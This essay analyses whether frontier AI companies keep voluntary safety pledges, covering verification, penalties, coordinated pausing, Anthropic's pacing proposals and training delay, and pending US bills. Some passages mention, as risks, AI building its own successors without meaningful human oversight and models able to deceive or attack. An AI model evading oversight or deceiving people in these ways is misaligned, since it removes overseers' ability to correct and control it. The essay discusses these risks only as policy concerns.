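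The quality of the checks matters, as well as whether they happen. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about a failed check, and a duty to fix what testers find, all of which the nuclear industry had in some form.

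Comparing verification with penalties may therefore be a mistake, because in the two-company example neither has any effect without the other. In the cases where checking seemed to work without a penalty, the company or the scientist already had something to gain from a good result.

### Cheap promises and costly ones

The simplest explanation is that companies keep promises that do little harm to their business and drop the rest, whatever form the promises take. Gallagher cites a prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that company safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns, so even a company that began with safety in mind would have to act like any other to keep its funding.

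The bans on military use best fit the pattern of promises lasting only while they are easy to keep. They lasted while military customers mattered little and disappeared within about thirteen months of each other once those customers mattered more. The two Seoul promises are also useful to compare, because the same companies made them in the same text on the same day. All the leading American developers eventually published frameworks, but four leading companies weakened or voided their pledges to pause. The two promises also differ in precision and in how easily outsiders can check them, so how hard they are to keep is not the only possible reason for the different outcomes.

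Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons are the worst fit for the idea that companies keep easy promises and break hard ones, because Anthropic kept a hard one. The missing frameworks are the next worst fit, since publishing them would have taken IBM or Samsung very little effort. Their absence is easier to explain, though, because it may come from laziness or a lawyer's caution about publishing anything.

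This explanation can also become circular, because whenever a company keeps a promise, one can conclude that keeping it must have required little sacrifice. The explanation is useful only if someone estimates beforehand how many weeks of delay or how much lost revenue the promise would cause, and then checks what the company does.

### The prospect of a law

Companies may also keep pledges only while they expect a law. The best support for this is that companies published many new and revised frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached, though by then the laws had already passed. The White House commitments might have been a better test, but the only systematic scoring of companies' compliance ends three weeks before the Trump administration took office.

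Fear of regulation explains government testing in 2025 least well, because access became deeper in a year when federal regulation looked unlikely. It also doesn't easily explain the retreat from halt promises, much of which happened while the European duties were taking effect and California was turning SB 53 into law. A company that feared regulation would have had a reason to look more careful in those months.

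The prospects for a federal law have changed again since the accord. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, after a period in which AI legislation had largely stalled. Some of the accord's deadlines fall before that change and others after it. If all six companies meet them, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the companies valued the commitments themselves or acted with the new Congress in mind. Their conduct in a year when no bill is moving would be more informative, but such a year may not come soon.

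### Whether companies would slow down together

The best argument for coordination is that the companies themselves say they would slow down if their rivals did. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and warned that AI might be nearing the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, expressed support for the idea at about the same time.

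Employees went further on 28 July. More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies, including senior executives, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared a coming explosion in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

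People who ask for a way to slow their own employer's main business deserve to be taken seriously, but in this case the employers did not object. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, and the company endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reproduces the endorsement. In it, OpenAI says it expects that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which commits the company to nothing today.

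These statements could be sincere in either version of the two-company example, since in both versions each company would rather they both held back than both released. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still expect to cheat, or be cheated, under an agreement to do so. Its statements therefore don't show which game it is in. An offer with terms would be better evidence, especially if outsiders could detect whether the company that made the offer had broken them.

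#### What the offers leave out

None of the companies offered to pause first, and they left the terms of a pause undefined. Leicht (2026) thinks governments will try to pace AI fairly soon, but writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". Defending any one way of pacing AI is much harder than favoring pacing in general. At Seoul, too, the companies agreed on a principle and left its content for later.

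Even a company willing to pause a release needs someone with the authority to halt it. The Future of Life Institute finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could do so independently of its executives. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group. If the people who gain most from a release decide whether to pause it, rivals have little reason to rely on the company's commitment to pause.

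Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a more definite arrangement in September, an industry body to test advanced models before release. Hassabis had proposed the idea in July. Elon Musk called for leading developers, including three or four Chinese ones, to test each other's models. Either arrangement would give the companies a common judge, which the Seoul text lacks, but neither would settle what happens to a model that fails.

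#### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's first moves

The most developed proposals come from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) set out three steps in September. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Limits on pace would require other companies to take part, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. If he is right, companies have failed to coordinate partly because the law may not allow it.

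He also says he did not want a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive or attack anyone coherently, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is reasonable, but a company can always use it to claim that it is too early to slow down.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a five-part law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for frontier development in general. One of the speed limits would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but adds in passing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe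 that nobody could build AI safely. That promise has no exception for rivals, but it applies only if Anthropic's own leaders come to hold that belief.

Anthropic has moved first on some of this. It will wait 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model in research to make future models more capable. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. The Straits Times reports that it also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

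Anthropic's delay shows that at least one company will slow down somewhat without the others. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay, and no pledge or threshold required it. That makes it better evidence of restraint than most of the promises in the table. He announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, with a new Congress on the way, so concern for the company's reputation may have contributed to the decision.

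The 14-day wait is between about a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. The gap may reflect competition, with Anthropic doing as much as it will do alone and leaving the rest until a rule covers everyone. But it could also reflect a company doing the easy part now and recommending the hard part to legislators. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a critic who wants development to stop, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total.

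Amodei would answer that small steps spread from one company to another. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI did announce its own embedded assessors a month after Anthropic's arrangement with METR. But other companies did not adopt Anthropic's promise to pause, and Anthropic eventually gave it up. Companies seem more likely to copy practices that don't slow them down.

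Supporting a binding rule is a harder test of a company's sincerity than supporting a voluntary agreement, and the evidence on this test is mixed. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on outside assessment, in September. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping a dangerous release legally harder. The five principles that Amodei published six weeks later go further on pace. It would be useful to know which of the two texts Anthropic's lobbyists are circulating this winter.

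### Limits of the comparison

The thirteen cases are not enough to separate the effects of six ingredients that tend to occur together. Isolating one would require two cases that differ only in that ingredient. The closest example is Responsible Care before and after it introduced auditors, but it comes from a different industry.

The AI cases are also not independent. OpenAI and Google appear in every row except the one on Anthropic's own limits. When either company changes its strategy, several rows change at once, so those changes are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. Much else changed over the same three years, including the models' abilities and the money at stake.

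Companies chose which pledges to sign, and they drafted the text of the accord. The scientists of 1974 also chose which experiments to name. If people mostly promise what they already mean to do, a good record shows that they predicted their own behavior well.

Outsiders know only what somebody discloses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Gallagher cites, found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain because outside checks on compliance were still limited. Outsiders can miss restraint as well as breaches. Anthropic's training delay had already begun when Amodei's essay made it public, and another company might have abandoned a dangerous model without telling anyone.

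Penalties are the hardest factor to assess. The European Commission has been able to fine companies for only four months, California's fines are trivial for the companies they cover, and nobody is publicly known to have paid either. Because the cases include many burdensome promises with no penalty and hardly any with a serious one, they cannot show how much a serious penalty would help.

### What the bills in Congress would add

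Three bills, none of which is law, could supply some of the missing cases. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would mainly add verification and would set no binding federal safety standards. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes the July version, which she has since revised. That version required yearly audits with published results and continuous assessment of the largest developers by licensed organizations. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Auditors under the White House accord have no such stated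 duty.

That version also set fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day, whereas California's law sets them per violation only. A six-week breach could cost $42 million, which is less than one day's revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year, so the power to suspend a model would matter much more than the fines.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would add to the halt promise by requiring developers to get outside approval before releasing an advanced model. A company would no longer be the only judge of whether its own model was safe. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official.

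The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to adding coordination. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, and models would have to meet common government standards. CAISI could also impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which would give every developer under American law a shared limit that none has offered to adopt first. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties and emergency powers. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.
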